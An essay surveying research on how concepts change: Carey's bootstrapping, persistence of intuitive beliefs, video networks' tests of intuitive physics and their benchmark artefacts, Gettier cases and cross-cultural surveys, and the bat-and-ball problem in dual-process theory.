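If people can think only with the concepts they have, it is not obvious how they could acquire a really new one. In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), Carey proposes that they do so through a process she calls bootstrapping. Learners first pick up a set of symbols and how they relate to one another, without much idea of what the symbols stand for. They then give the symbols meaning by comparing them with things they understand and by pushing a familiar idea to an extreme case.

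One of Carey's examples comes from Carol Smith's lessons on weight and density. Many children in the middle years of school don't distinguish "heavy" from "heavy for its size". They say that steel is heavier than wood, and also that a tiny piece of polystyrene weighs nothing, because they can't feel its weight. In the lessons, a computer drew objects as groups of boxes with dots in them. Six boxes with three dots each have 18 dots, and so do nine boxes with two dots each. Children could learn to count and compare these pictures without knowing any physics.

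The teacher then explained that the number of boxes stood for an object's size and the number of dots for its weight. The two pictures now represented objects that weighed the same, although one was smaller and made of a denser material. "Dots per box" changed from a feature of a drawing into a way to think about density, for which the child had previously lacked a separate concept.

An extreme case helped revise the concept of weight. If you keep cutting a piece of polystyrene in half, the pieces eventually feel as if they weigh nothing. But if they really weighed nothing, putting them back together would give an object that weighed nothing. So even the smallest piece must weigh something, and weight can't be the same as how heavy an object feels in the hand.

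A student could acquire Newton's concept of force in a similar way. She learns "net force", "acceleration" and the equation that relates them, and can calculate with them while still believing in impetus. Galileo's argument about slopes may then help her. Without friction, a ball that rolls down one slope and up another will climb back to the height it started from. If that height is one metre, the ball travels about 10 metres along a slope that rises by one metre in ten, and about 100 metres along one that rises by one in a hundred. On level ground it can never regain its height, so it never stops. The student now has a case, consistent with her equation, in which motion needs no force.

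The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected to theories of this kind. He argued that learners acquire concepts by testing hypotheses, and that nobody can test a hypothesis they can't yet represent. Carey replies that the half-understood symbols already have a structure that the learner's earlier concepts lacked. This seems a good reply for density, where the display plainly shows the relation between dots and boxes. It is less clear how a learner chooses the right analogy from the many that would fit the symbols, though a good teacher probably guides much of that choice.

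### What remains of the old concept

Bootstrapping explains how a learner gets a new concept but doesn't settle what happens to the old one. Shtulman and Valcarcel (2012), in *Scientific knowledge suppresses but does not supplant earlier intuitions*, tested this with 150 college students, who judged as fast as they could whether each of 200 statements was true. The statements covered five ideas from each of ten subjects, including mechanics, astronomy, evolution and fractions. Of the four statements about each idea, one was true both scientifically and intuitively, one was false both ways, and two were true in one way but false in the other. For example, "the moon revolves around the earth" is true and seems true, while "the earth revolves around the sun" is true but conflicts with what we see every day.

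In all ten subjects, the students were slower and less accurate when science and intuition disagreed. The slower correct answers are the more interesting result, because a student who answered correctly evidently knew the science. Her delay suggests that she still had to overrule an answer from the old concept.

Other possible explanations are that conflicting statements are less familiar or that the students learned the science poorly. Shtulman and Harrington (2016) found the same pattern in adults with an average age of 65, who had known the science for decades, so poor learning is less likely to be the full explanation. In a 2009 study by Goldberg and Thompson-Schill, biology professors were slower to classify plants than animals as living things. *Priming Counterintuitive Scientific Ideas* reviews brain scan findings that areas involved in suppressing responses become more active when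 people reason about counterintuitive science. This gives some support to the idea that people are suppressing an earlier concept, but those areas also become more active during many kinds of difficult task, so the scans alone can't show it.

Teaching can still make a large difference to what people say when they have time to think. Richard Hake (1998) collected results from 6,542 students in 62 introductory physics courses. The students took tests of basic mechanics such as the Force Concept Inventory, in which the wrong options are common beliefs about motion. Hake calculated how much of the possible improvement each class achieved. The average was 23 per cent in classes that relied on lectures and 48 per cent in classes where students made predictions, argued about them and got immediate feedback. A class that began with 45 per cent of answers right would reach about 58 per cent with lectures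 and 71 per cent with the more interactive teaching. Teachers had chosen their own methods and volunteered their results, so part of the gap may be due to keener teachers.

Some learners also gain more than others from the same lesson. In *How Children's Cognitive Reflection Shapes Their Science Understanding*, Young and Shtulman (2020) gave children aged 5 to 12 quick true-or-false statements about life and matter before and after a short lesson. The children also did brain teasers with a tempting wrong answer. Those who resisted the tempting answers were more accurate on counterintuitive statements and improved more after the lesson. If old concepts do persist, teachers should probably train students to notice when an intuition needs checking, as well as explaining the science.

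### Networks that learn from watching

All of these tests rely on language or drawing, so they can't be used with infants. Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman (1985) instead showed five-month-olds a screen that swung backwards, like a drawbridge, towards a box. The infants looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the box than when it stopped there. The usual interpretation is that they expected the hidden box to still be there, although critics have suggested simpler reasons for looking longer.

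Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, gave a similar test to V-JEPA, a neural network from Meta that learns from ordinary video without labels. One part, the encoder, turns patches of video into lists of numbers. In training, the engineers hide some patches, and another part, the predictor, predicts their lists from the remaining patches. To measure surprise, the experimenters gave the trained network the start of a clip, had it predict the lists for what came next, and took the average gap between the predicted and actual numbers. Each test pairs a possible clip with an impossible one, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and isn't there when the screen falls. The network is right if its surprise is higher for the impossible clip, so guessing would give 50 per cent.

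V-JEPA was right on 98 per cent of pairs in a collection of clips called IntPhys, and on 66 and 62 per cent in two others, GRASP and InfLevel. Untrained networks were close to 50 per cent on IntPhys, and a network that predicts pixels and two chatbots of the time did only slightly better. A version of V-JEPA trained on just 128 hours of unique video scored above 70 per cent on every property that IntPhys tests. All versions struggled with solidity and collisions, where one object has to affect another. Garrido and colleagues concluded that a learner can acquire these expectations without innate knowledge of objects, which Spelke and others had thought necessary.

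Later work has removed much of the support for this conclusion. Each impossible clip in IntPhys joins the start of one computer-generated video to the end of another. The videos have a faint, unnoticeable grain, which changes at the join. In *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics*, Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues (2026) describe a detector that only measures how much the static background changes at the point where the two clips of a pair first differ. The detector does not represent objects, yet it found the impossible clip in 99.8 per cent of pairs. They then repaired the videos so that the grain stays the same across the join, and tested several networks again. The last column of the table gives scores on IntPhys 2, a harder set with realistic scenes and moving cameras.

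| Network | Original IntPhys | Repaired IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, second-largest version | 87.3% | 69.4% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2.1, largest version | 92.4% | 64.6% | 47.2% |
| AVJ-WM, a 2026 Meta network that learns from video and sound | 99.4% | 70.8% | 49.0% |

The table omits the network that scored 98 per cent because Villar-Corrales and colleagues did not test it on the repaired videos. Its successors still do better than guessing on those videos, so they learn something about how objects behave, but much less than the original scores suggested. On IntPhys 2, none of these networks' scores can be distinguished from guessing. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) introduced that test in *IntPhys 2* and found that people judged 96.4 per cent of its clips correctly.

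Language models that accept video have improved more quickly. The best one Bordes and colleagues tried scored about 56 per cent overall on IntPhys 2. In 2026 GPT-6 Astra reached 77.4 per cent and Gemini-4 Argon 74.6 per cent, even though they judged each clip without a matched one for comparison. These models learn from a great deal of text as well as video, so their scores are weak evidence about what a model can learn from video alone.

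### What the surprise score leaves out

A network's prediction error may be high on an impossible clip for reasons unrelated to its impossibility. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) tested this with clips of a falling ball in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims in Video World*. The ball fell towards a solid platform or a hole, and in each case it either stopped at the level of the platform or kept falling. Stopping is normal on the platform but impossible over the hole. V-JEPA 2 had higher average errors when the ball stopped in both cases, so over the platform its error was higher for the normal event. When Hristov and colleagues treated any error above a single cut-off as a sign of impossibility, they wrongly flagged about 69 per cent of the normal clips.

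A network's surprise may also come from a part of the picture that doesn't show the violation. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked the patches in which each violation becomes visible and compared the errors there with the errors across the whole picture. For one small network trained on video from children's head cameras, the two measures led to different results on 28.7 per cent of pairs. They also tested the networks on whether an object's changes of direction fit the principle of inertia, which students break when they draw a ball curving after it leaves a tube. All four networks they compared scored below 50 per cent by either measure.

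Training on what children see has not helped much so far. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained a V-JEPA network on 472 hours of video from cameras on three young children's heads. It scored 50 per cent on IntPhys 2, compared with 52 per cent for V-JEPA 2, which had trained on more than 1.7 million hours of video. The cameras recorded only a small part of what the children saw and nothing of what they felt when they pushed or dropped things. Su and colleagues suspect that this missing experience matters, which would fit the finding that people are better at catching a ball than at drawing its path.

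Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, trained simple classifiers to read physical quantities from V-JEPA 2's internal activations. The classifiers could read a rolling ball's speed from the early layers, but its direction only from about a third of the way through the network. The patterns that carried direction were nearly unrelated to those that separated possible from impossible clips. A simulator of the kind Battaglia proposed would use the direction of motion to decide what is possible, so this is evidence against the network having one. But the possible and impossible clips came from the original IntPhys, so the classifiers that separated them may have detected the change of grain rather than the impossible physics.

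*Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested whether the video model V-JEPA 2 treats a hidden object as still existing. The study hid a moving ball and compared the model's prediction for the hidden area with scenes with and without the ball. At first the prediction was closer to the scene with the ball in 92 per cent of cases. About a quarter of a second later it was closer to the empty scene in every case, though a faint trace of the ball remained. The encoder's representations of the full scenes clearly differed depending on whether a ball was there, so it was the predictor that lost track of it.

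Xie and Alanwar then trained the predictor for 3,000 more steps on artificial scenes in which a ball goes into a box that later opens. Afterwards the network predicted the ball in the box every time, where before it hardly ever had, and its score on the original IntPhys rose from 84.2 to 93.3 per cent. Training on scenes without boxes also raised the score, but it didn't lead the network to predict the ball. Brief training can therefore change what a network predicts about a hidden object, but the usual test doesn't show whether it has.

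## Gettier cases and the concept of knowledge

A physics student can find out that her concept of force is wrong by watching where a ball goes. Philosophers who ask what knowledge is have no comparable observation to make. They usually propose a definition, imagine a case, and ask whether the person in it knows something. If the definition implies that she does, but nearly everyone feels sure that she doesn't, they change the definition or give it up.

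### Smith, Jones and the ten coins

By the middle of the twentieth century, many philosophers defined knowledge as justified true belief. On this definition, a person knows something if and only if it is true, she believes it and she is justified in believing it. A gambler who guesses the winning horse doesn't know which horse will win, because she has no justification. A shopper with good reason to think that the stone in her necklace is a diamond doesn't know that it is one if the jeweller has sold her a fake.

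Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, described two cases in which someone has a justified true belief but still lacks knowledge. In the more famous case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted the coins in Jones's pocket and found ten. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket, though he has never counted them. His conclusion is true, and he is justified in believing it because he deduced it from something for which he had strong evidence, yet he doesn't seem to know it.

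Gettier assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false. He also assumed that if she is justified in believing one thing and correctly deduces another from it, she is justified in believing the second. A critic could reject either assumption, but would then have to accept something implausible. If nobody could be justified in believing a falsehood, for example, the shopper would have had no justification for thinking that her necklace was a diamond.

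Most philosophers who read the article agreed that Smith lacked knowledge. They had been like native speakers who can hear that a sentence is wrong but have misstated the rule of grammar. Accepting the verdict changed how they described their concept of knowledge, though the concept itself may have stayed the same.

In the same year Michael Clark proposed adding a condition, that a person knows something only if all the grounds for her belief are true. This explains why Smith doesn't know, since he relied on the false claim that Jones would get the job. In 1974 Richard Feldman described a kind of counterexample that can be adapted to Smith's case. Suppose Smith reasons more cautiously, relying only on the claims that the president has named a certain man as the one who will get the job and that this man has ten coins in his pocket. Both claims are true, and he concludes, as before, that the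 man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. He is still right by luck and still doesn't seem to know, so Clark's condition is not enough.

Philosophers have since proposed dozens of further conditions, but none has won wide acceptance (Machery, Stich and colleagues, *Gettier Across Cultures*, 2015). Linda Zagzebski gave a general reason for this in 1994. If a person could meet every condition in a definition except truth, we can imagine someone who does so through bad luck, such as the president's mistake. We can then add good luck that makes the belief true, such as the coins in Smith's pocket, so that the person meets the whole definition but still lacks knowledge. A definition avoids this problem only if its other conditions guarantee truth, and it is hard to find conditions that do so without ruling out much of what we ordinarily call knowledge. Timothy Williamson concluded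 that nobody can define knowledge in simpler terms, and that philosophers should instead use it to explain belief and justification.

### Why the verdict should count

Saul Kripke said of a claim's intuitiveness, "I think it is very heavy evidence in favor of anything, myself." Lamblin (2012), in *Intuitions and Experimental Philosophy*, quotes this and also reports Peter van Inwagen's suspicion that philosophers call their beliefs intuitions because the word sounds more authoritative. If Kripke is right, there should be some explanation of how an intuition about an imaginary job applicant can be evidence about what knowledge is.

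George Bealer argues that nobody can fully possess a concept and be mostly wrong about which cases it covers. Suppose a woman starts using the word "multigon" for pentagons, octagons and other many-sided figures, and has never wondered whether a triangle is one. When the question comes up, she will have an intuition, and Bealer argues that it will generally be right if she fully understands her concept and is thinking clearly. If she kept getting such cases wrong, we would have to say that she had some other concept. This also explains how good philosophers could accept a bad definition of knowledge, since they would have judged Smith's case correctly but had not thought of one like it.

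But Bealer's guarantee covers only people who understand a concept fully and think about it in good conditions, and nobody can tell by introspection whether they are one of them. Two people who disagree about Smith can each accuse the other of not fully understanding the concept of knowledge. Logicians surely understood sets well enough, yet a false principle about sets seemed true to them.

Elijah Chudnoff compares intuition with sight. Someone who sees a cup is inclined to believe that it is there, and she also seems to be aware of the cup itself, which makes her belief true. Chudnoff thinks that an intuition similarly makes a person seem aware of what makes a claim true. If you picture pushing out a dent in a flat shape, it is obvious that the area grows, and you also seem to see why. A hunch that three words are connected doesn't make you seem aware of the connection, so the theory explains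 why some intuitions deserve more trust than others.

It fits the verdict on Smith less well. If readers seemed to be aware of what makes it true that Smith doesn't know, we would expect them to agree about what that is, but they have disagreed for sixty years. Greve (2018), in *Skill and Scepticism*, accepts that intuitions, like the Müller-Lyer illusion, can go on misleading people who know better. He argues that intuitions have little or no value as evidence on the questions that interest us most, partly because descriptions of imaginary cases often have no definite meaning.

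Williamson thinks we judge whether Smith knows by imagining the situation and asking what would be true in it, which requires no special kind of experience. A walker who sees a falling rock stop against a bush uses the same ability when she judges that it would otherwise have rolled into the lake. People depend on this ability every day, and they also judge every day whether real people know things. Anyone who distrusts these abilities in philosophy therefore has to explain why she trusts them elsewhere. But practice with ordinary cases may not prepare people for odd ones. The fire crews who recognised most house fires at a glance had to invent new methods when an oil pumping station burned. Similarly, truth, good reasons and the absence of luck nearly always go together in daily life, so we rarely have to decide whether someone knows something when one of them is missing.

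In a 2012 book, Herman Cappelen denied that philosophers rely on intuitions. He examined famous thought experiments and found that philosophers usually argue for their verdicts, and that by "intuitively" they often mean something like "roughly speaking". Gettier's article supports him. The word "intuition" doesn't appear in it, and Gettier gives a reason why Smith doesn't know, which is that his belief is true because of coins he has never counted. However, philosophers have kept the verdict while rejecting one explanation after another of why Smith lacks knowledge. This is hard to explain if they accepted the verdict only because of an argument.

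### Testing the verdict on other people

For decades philosophers wrote that "we" would say Smith doesn't know, without asking anyone outside their profession. In *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, Weinberg, Nichols and Stich (2001) asked students at Rutgers University in New Jersey about a similar story. Jill has driven a Buick for years, so Bob thinks that she drives an American car. He doesn't realise that a thief has taken it and that she has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. Of 66 students from Western backgrounds, 74 per cent said that Bob only believes that Jill drives an American car, compared with 43 per cent of 23 East Asian students and 39 per cent of 23 South Asian students.

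Weinberg and his colleagues had expected Western and East Asian students to differ, because psychologists had found that East Asians tended to group things by overall similarity, while Westerners paid more attention to causes. Bob's belief is very similar to ordinary knowledge, but the car that caused it is gone. Weinberg's group argued that if intuitions differ in this way, philosophers who derive rules for thinking from them will end up with different rules for different ethnic groups, which would be preposterous.

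Each of the smaller groups had only 23 students, so three different answers would have moved the result by 13 points. Three other teams later looked for the difference and did not find it. Ernest Sosa suggested that people might also be imagining the story differently. For example, a reader who assumes that a loyal Buick driver would always buy another American car may think Bob's reason is still good.

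Machery and colleagues then put the question to people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States, in their own languages. In the story they used, Paul Jones's wife Mary is late home. He phones a hospital, learns that a Mary Jones has been admitted after a car crash, and rushes out. The patient is another woman of the same name, but his wife has had a heart attack and is in a different hospital. The researchers asked whether Paul knew that his wife was in hospital, and also whether he knew it or only felt as if he did. The second question matters because people sometimes use "know" for a feeling of certainty, as in "she just knew her horse would win, but it lost".

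Machery and colleagues excluded participants who misunderstood the stories or thought the beliefs in them unjustified, leaving 245 of 521. On the second question, between 65 and 95 per cent of those remaining in each country said that Paul lacked knowledge, and likewise for a similar character. On the plain question, most of the Indian participants said that both characters knew. The researchers suspect this is because the usual Bengali word for "know", *jáná*, covers some of what English speakers mean by "believe".

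*The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia* (2017) reported a larger study of 2,230 people at 24 sites, who used 17 languages. When asked whether Paul knew or only thought he knew, most people at 23 of the sites denied that he knew, usually between 70 and 90 per cent of them. Those sites included a group of Nasa people in Colombia, who do not live in an industrial society. The exception was a sample of 21 Bedouins in Israel, which was too small to show much. Men's and women's answers did not differ.

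Answers to the plain question were much more mixed. Most people in Britain, Brazil, China and South Korea said that Paul did not know, but most people in France, Italy, Iran and Lebanon said that he did, and opinion was split almost evenly at about half of the sites. It isn't obvious which question is better. The plain one may pick up loose uses of "know", while the other may suggest a distinction people would not have drawn themselves. Still, the results make it unlikely that the verdict is peculiar to the West, contrary to what the 2001 figures had seemed to suggest.

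### The same kind of luck in a different story

Even if people everywhere share the verdict on Paul, they may not share it on other cases with the same structure. In another story, Wanda glances at a station clock that reads 4:15 and concludes that it is 4:15. She is right, but the clock stopped two days earlier. Bertrand Russell used a stopped clock to make a similar point in 1948. In *Gettier Was Framed!* (2018), Machery, Stich and colleagues gave 298 Americans either Paul's story or Wanda's. Before or after that story, everyone also read about a shopper who mistakes a fake diamond for a real one. The table shows how many denied that Paul or Wanda had knowledge.

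| | "Does he or she know?" | "Knows, or only feels as if he or she knows?" |
|---|---|---|
| Paul and the hospital | 76.4% | 85.1% |
| Wanda and the clock | 35.3% | 63.3% |
| Either story, read first | 61.5% | 79.1% |
| Either story, read after the fake diamond | 49.7% | 69.0% |

The effect of order is about ten points, so chance could account for some of it. In another experiment, with 303 people, reading first about a man who plainly knows that a table is red made no difference. Machery and colleagues suggest that people compare a belief with a prototype of knowledge, much as they compare an animal with a typical bird. On this view, the shopper's story makes truth seem more important because she lacks knowledge due to her false belief, so the truth of Wanda's belief then counts for more in her favour.

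The gap between Paul and Wanda is much larger, at 41 points on the plain question. Machery and colleagues say that the stories differ only in irrelevant details, and that we should suspend judgement about both verdicts until someone shows which is right. But the details may be relevant. Paul has an obviously false belief about which hospital his wife is in, and he relies on someone else's word, while Wanda relies on her own eyes. Someone who thinks these differences matter to knowledge could consistently accept both verdicts, but she would still have to explain why they matter, which the survey doesn't show.

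The kind of evidence also affects whether people think someone knows something. Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman (2012) described a man who leaves his watch on a table and takes a shower, while a burglar replaces the watch with a cheap one. Most people said that the man still knew there was a watch on the table. They were less willing to attribute knowledge when the evidence had been misleading from the start. Gonnerman, Singh and Toomey ran three experiments on this contrast in *Authentic and Apparent Evidence Gettier Cases Across American and Indian Nationalities* and found that some results differed between the two countries.

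In the largest test so far, Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Registered Replication Report*, gave three pairs of stories to 4,724 people in 19 regions. They were repeating part of Turri, Buckwalter and Blouw (2015), in *Knowledge and Luck*, who had found no reliable difference between ordinary knowledge and a lucky true belief. In the lucky case in that study, a character correctly identifies an animal without realising that it is surrounded by others of a species that looks identical. Hall and colleagues found that the odds of people granting knowledge were 1.86 times as high in ordinary cases as in lucky ones. But 43 per cent of the answers denied knowledge even in the ordinary cases. If the other 57 per cent granted it, about 41 per cent would grant it in the lucky cases, whereas philosophers had taken for granted that almost everyone would deny it. The size of the effect also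 varied from story to story.

### The expertise defence

Some philosophers reply that surveys of untrained people have as little bearing on philosophy as public opinion about electrons has on physics. They argue that philosophers have learned to read a case carefully, ignore irrelevant details, and distinguish knowing something from feeling certain of it. Some evidence suggests that careful thought makes a difference. In the 24-site study, Machery and colleagues gave people three brain teasers, each with a tempting wrong answer. The odds of denying that Paul knew were two to three times as high among people who solved all three as among people who solved none. But earlier studies had found no such effect.

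In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order of moral cases influenced professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. In 2015 they asked some participants to wait and consider different ways of describing each case before answering. This did not reduce the effects of order and wording, and philosophers who claimed expertise on those cases were no less affected. The results show that training in philosophy doesn't always protect people from these effects, but they don't show that philosophers are as easily influenced in their judgments about knowledge, because the cases were about ethics.

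In a 2020 study, Starmans and Friedman compared verdicts about knowledge from 204 philosophers, 1,581 academics from other disciplines and 336 people from outside universities. The other academics mostly agreed with the general public and granted knowledge in some Gettier cases in which philosophers denied it. Philosophers may have learned to see something that other people miss. Another possible explanation, which Weinberg, Nichols and Stich suggested in 2001, is that philosophy teachers train students to share their intuitions, or drive away those who don't.

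Unlike a fire commander, who finds out whether the floor collapsed, a philosopher who judges that Smith doesn't know can check the verdict only against other verdicts, mostly those of other philosophers. This is poor feedback by the standards Kahneman and Klein set for skilled intuition. Greve thinks philosophers can have a different skill, which he calls sceptical skill. A person with this skill may have as many misleading intuitions as anyone else but recognises which to distrust. The logicians who rejected the principle about sets had this skill, but they also had a proof that the principle led to a contradiction, and nobody has a comparable proof about Smith.

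### What the concept should be

If everyone agreed about Smith, we would know how people use the word "know", but not whether they would be better off using it differently. Conceptual engineering is the attempt to work out what a concept should be, and to improve it if necessary. Rudolf Carnap described a version of it in 1950. People once counted whales as fish, and zoologists replaced the everyday concept with a narrower one because it allowed them to state more general truths about the animals it covered. The fact that a whale seems like a fish was no argument against the change.

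Brian Weatherson used similar reasoning in 2003 to defend the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. That definition is simple and agrees with most of our judgements about knowledge, while its rivals tend to be complicated. Perhaps, then, Smith does know, and we should overrule our intuition about him as zoologists overruled the intuition that whales are fish.

The choice depends partly on what we need the concept for. Edward Craig suggested in 1990 that people need it to pick out good sources of information. For that purpose it makes sense to exclude Wanda. She is right about the time today, but if she consults the same clock at noon tomorrow, she will mislead anyone who asks her. Turri and colleagues point out that we also consider what people knew when we decide whether they were entitled to act and whether to punish them. Luck seems to matter less here, since Paul was right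 to rush out whether or not he knew where his wife was. So one concept may not serve every purpose equally well. If Machery and colleagues are right about *jáná*, Bengali speakers already use one word for two concepts.

Peter Strawson objected to Carnap that replacing a concept changes the subject. Someone who wonders whether she can know anything about the future doesn't want an answer about a redesigned concept with the same name. This is a reason to keep a new concept close to the old one, and intuitions about cases are the best guide to what the old one covers. But those intuitions can't show that the old concept is worth keeping. The feeling that Wanda doesn't know what time it is comes from years of using the word "know" as other people do, and we would have that feeling whether or not a different concept would serve us better.

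## First answers to the bat-and-ball problem, in people and language models

People can check their intuition that Wanda doesn't know the time only against other people's intuitions. But in some problems, nearly everyone has the same intuition and simple arithmetic shows it is wrong. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. People have to work out the price of the ball.

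Most people immediately think the ball costs ten cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10, and the two together would cost $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1.00, so 2x + 1.00 = 1.10 and the ball costs five cents. People get ten cents by subtracting a dollar from $1.10. That would be correct if the bat cost a dollar, but it costs a dollar more than the ball.

Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, combined the bat-and-ball problem with two others to make the cognitive reflection test. In one, five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, and people must say how long 100 machines take to make 100. The answer is five minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, but the tempting answer is 100. In the other, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, and people must say when it covered half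 the lake. The answer is day 47, but many people say day 24.

Frederick gave the three-question test to 3,428 people, mostly American students. They got 1.24 answers right on average. A third got none right, and only 17 per cent got all three. Even at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, fewer than half got all three.

### Type 1 proposes, Type 2 sometimes corrects

Frederick had several reasons to think that the wrong answer comes to mind first, even for people who go on to get it right. Some of them had crossed out "10 cents" next to "5 cents" in the margin, but nobody had done the reverse. People who answered ten cents estimated that 92 per cent of others would solve the problem, while those who answered five cents estimated 62 per cent, presumably because they had noticed the tempting wrong answer. People also did much better on a similar problem without a tempting wrong answer,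 in which a banana and a bagel together cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel.

On the standard account, people first think of ten cents through Type 1 processing, and they give that answer unless they use Type 2 processing to check it and work out a better one. Checking takes effort, so most people don't do it. This account predicts that correct answers take longer, come more often from people who score well on tests of ability, and become rarer when people are hurried or distracted. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) reports that early studies supported all these predictions, in logic problems as well as in moral dilemmas and choices about sharing money.

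Scores on the test also predicted some decisions. Frederick asked people whether they would rather have $3,400 this month or $3,800 next month. Sixty per cent of those who had solved all three problems chose to wait, compared with 35 per cent of those who had solved none. Gaining 12 per cent by waiting a month is a very good return, and a person who thinks about the offer will probably see this. The two groups differed much less when the wait was ten years, a choice for which a person who thinks about it can find good reasons on both sides.

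### People who are right at once

Psychologists use the two-response method to find out what people answer before they deliberate. Participants give a hurried first answer and then an unhurried one. If the standard account is right, people who end up answering five cents should usually have said ten cents at first.

*The Smart System 1* (Bago and De Neys, 2019) reports seven studies of the bat-and-ball problem, in which people who were right after deliberating had often been right the first time. We calculate from figures in *From bias to sound intuiting* (Boissin, Caparos and colleagues, 2021) that, in the four groups tested, between 48 and 79 per cent of correct final answers had also been correct at first. These percentages come from few cases, because only 6 to 18 per cent of final answers were correct.

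Some of these people may have deliberated earlier in the experiment. Raoelison and De Neys (2019), in *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, gave 62 people 50 versions of the problem with different contents, without telling them whether they were right. Thirty-eight of them (61 per cent) were mostly wrong throughout. Another ten began with wrong answers and suddenly started getting the problems right, always within the first 20. The remaining 14 gave a correct final answer to the first problem, but only five of them had also been right in their hurried first answer. Most of the others needed to correct themselves only once or twice before their first answers were also right.

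An intuition that seems to have always been correct may therefore have formed only a few minutes earlier. Some people may also have already known the trick, since 17 of the 62 said at the end that they had seen the original problem before and answered it correctly. Still, the results show that people can stop needing to deliberate to get the correct answer, whereas the standard account tends to assume that they always need to.

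Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick returned to the problem in 2023 with 59 studies of more than 70,000 people. Byrd's *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* reports that they accept that some people answer correctly without reflection but doubt that most correct answers arise this way. Byrd's research, in which people think aloud as they work, put the rate of correct answers without reflection between 20 and 80 per cent, with the highest rates on the bat-and-ball problem. Meyer and Frederick also found that people often know they got ten cents by subtracting one number from the other. The usual textbook example of Type 1 processing is therefore imperfect, because people are supposed to be unaware of how an intuition arises.

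De Neys concedes that nobody can prove hurried people didn't deliberate, because dual-process theory doesn't say how many seconds of thought count as deliberation. But the same problem weakens the older experiments, which used the same kind of time pressure to support the standard account. He cites a large study in which hurrying or distracting people on a range of such problems lowered their accuracy only from 62 to 52 per cent.

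### Do people sense that ten cents is wrong?

De Neys also objects that the standard account doesn't explain what makes anyone stop and check. If only deliberation can produce the answer five cents, a person can't notice that it conflicts with ten cents until she has deliberated, and by then she no longer needs a reason to start. Some theorists propose a quick, easy check that runs all the time. But if an easy check could find the conflict, finding the right answer wouldn't take much effort either. Running intuition and deliberation together all the time would also solve the problem, but it would waste the effort that intuition is supposed to save. De Neys concludes that intuition must often produce both answers. A person could then start to deliberate because her intuitions disagree.

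People who answer ten cents may have some sense that something is wrong. De Neys, Rossi and Houdé (2013) tested this in *Bats, balls, and substitution sensitivity* by comparing the standard problem with a control version in which the bat costs a dollar, so ten cents is correct. De Neys reports that, across many such studies, people who answer ten cents to the standard problem are usually slower and less confident than they are on the control version, though some studies found no difference.

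Before Boissin and colleagues explained the bat-and-ball problem to anyone, people who gave a wrong first answer were only about two to five percentage points less confident than when they correctly solved a control problem. Such a small difference doesn't fit well with the idea that people get a clear warning, and Frederick's participants who answered ten cents thought that nearly everyone would get the problem right. The words "more than" might also make the standard problem feel slightly harder to someone who has no idea of the correct answer.

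*Conflict detection with invalid inferences* (Kosourikhina and Handley, 2025) challenges the idea that such signs show an intuitive grasp of logic. One of its examples is the argument that all flowers need water and roses need water, so roses are flowers. Many people accept it because the conclusion is true. If we replace "roses" with "humans", the argument has the same form, but its flaw is obvious. An apparent sense of logic may therefore depend on whether the conclusion is believable.

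Some people keep their first answer even when told the correct one. Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023) quotes Meyer and Frederick's version, in which the total is $110 and the correct answer is $5. When Meyer and Frederick asked people to consider whether the answer could be $5, most still said $10. When they told people that the answer was $5 and asked them to enter it, 23 per cent still got it wrong. Some of them were probably not reading carefully. But if Type 2 processing only needed a prompt to correct Type 1, these hints should have worked better.

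### Changing the first answer with an explanation

Boissin and colleagues tested whether a short explanation could change people's first answers or only help them correct those answers afterwards. Participants solved problems about things such as pens and pencils, with eight seconds for the first answer and unlimited time for the final one. Midway through, some of them read explanations of the bat-and-ball problem and two similar ones. Without mentioning algebra, these explained that if the ball cost ten cents, the total would be $1.20, and then showed that five cents works. The table shows the percentage of problems with a trap that people solved in the second study, which had 90 participants.

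| | First answer, before | First answer, after | Final answer, before | Final answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With explanations | 8.3% | 54.0% | 15.3% | 62.5% |
| Without explanations | 5.2% | 11.3% | 6.4% | 12.1% |

Most of the improvement appeared in people's first answers, and those who learned from the explanation seldom had to correct themselves. Of the 47 people in the group that got explanations, 34 came back two months later. Their first answers had been right 6.4 per cent of the time before the explanations and 57.8 per cent just afterwards, and were still right 40 per cent of the time when they returned. Another round of explanations raised this to about 70 per cent.

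Boissin and colleagues tested whether people who had the bat-and-ball problem explained to them had learned only to halve the first number that came to mind. In one new problem, a bat and two balls cost $2.60 together, and the bat costs $2 more than the two balls. The tempting answer for the price of one ball is 60 cents, and halving it gives 30, but the correct answer is 15. Correct first answers to such problems rose from 5.7 to about 28 per cent after the explanations. People who had learned from the explanations also gave fewer halved answers than before, so at least some of them had understood the structure of the problem.

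However, the people who read the explanations did no better than the other group on a question about how long 40 carpenters take to make 40 chairs, or on one about overtaking the runner in second place. About a third of them still got the bat-and-ball problems wrong.

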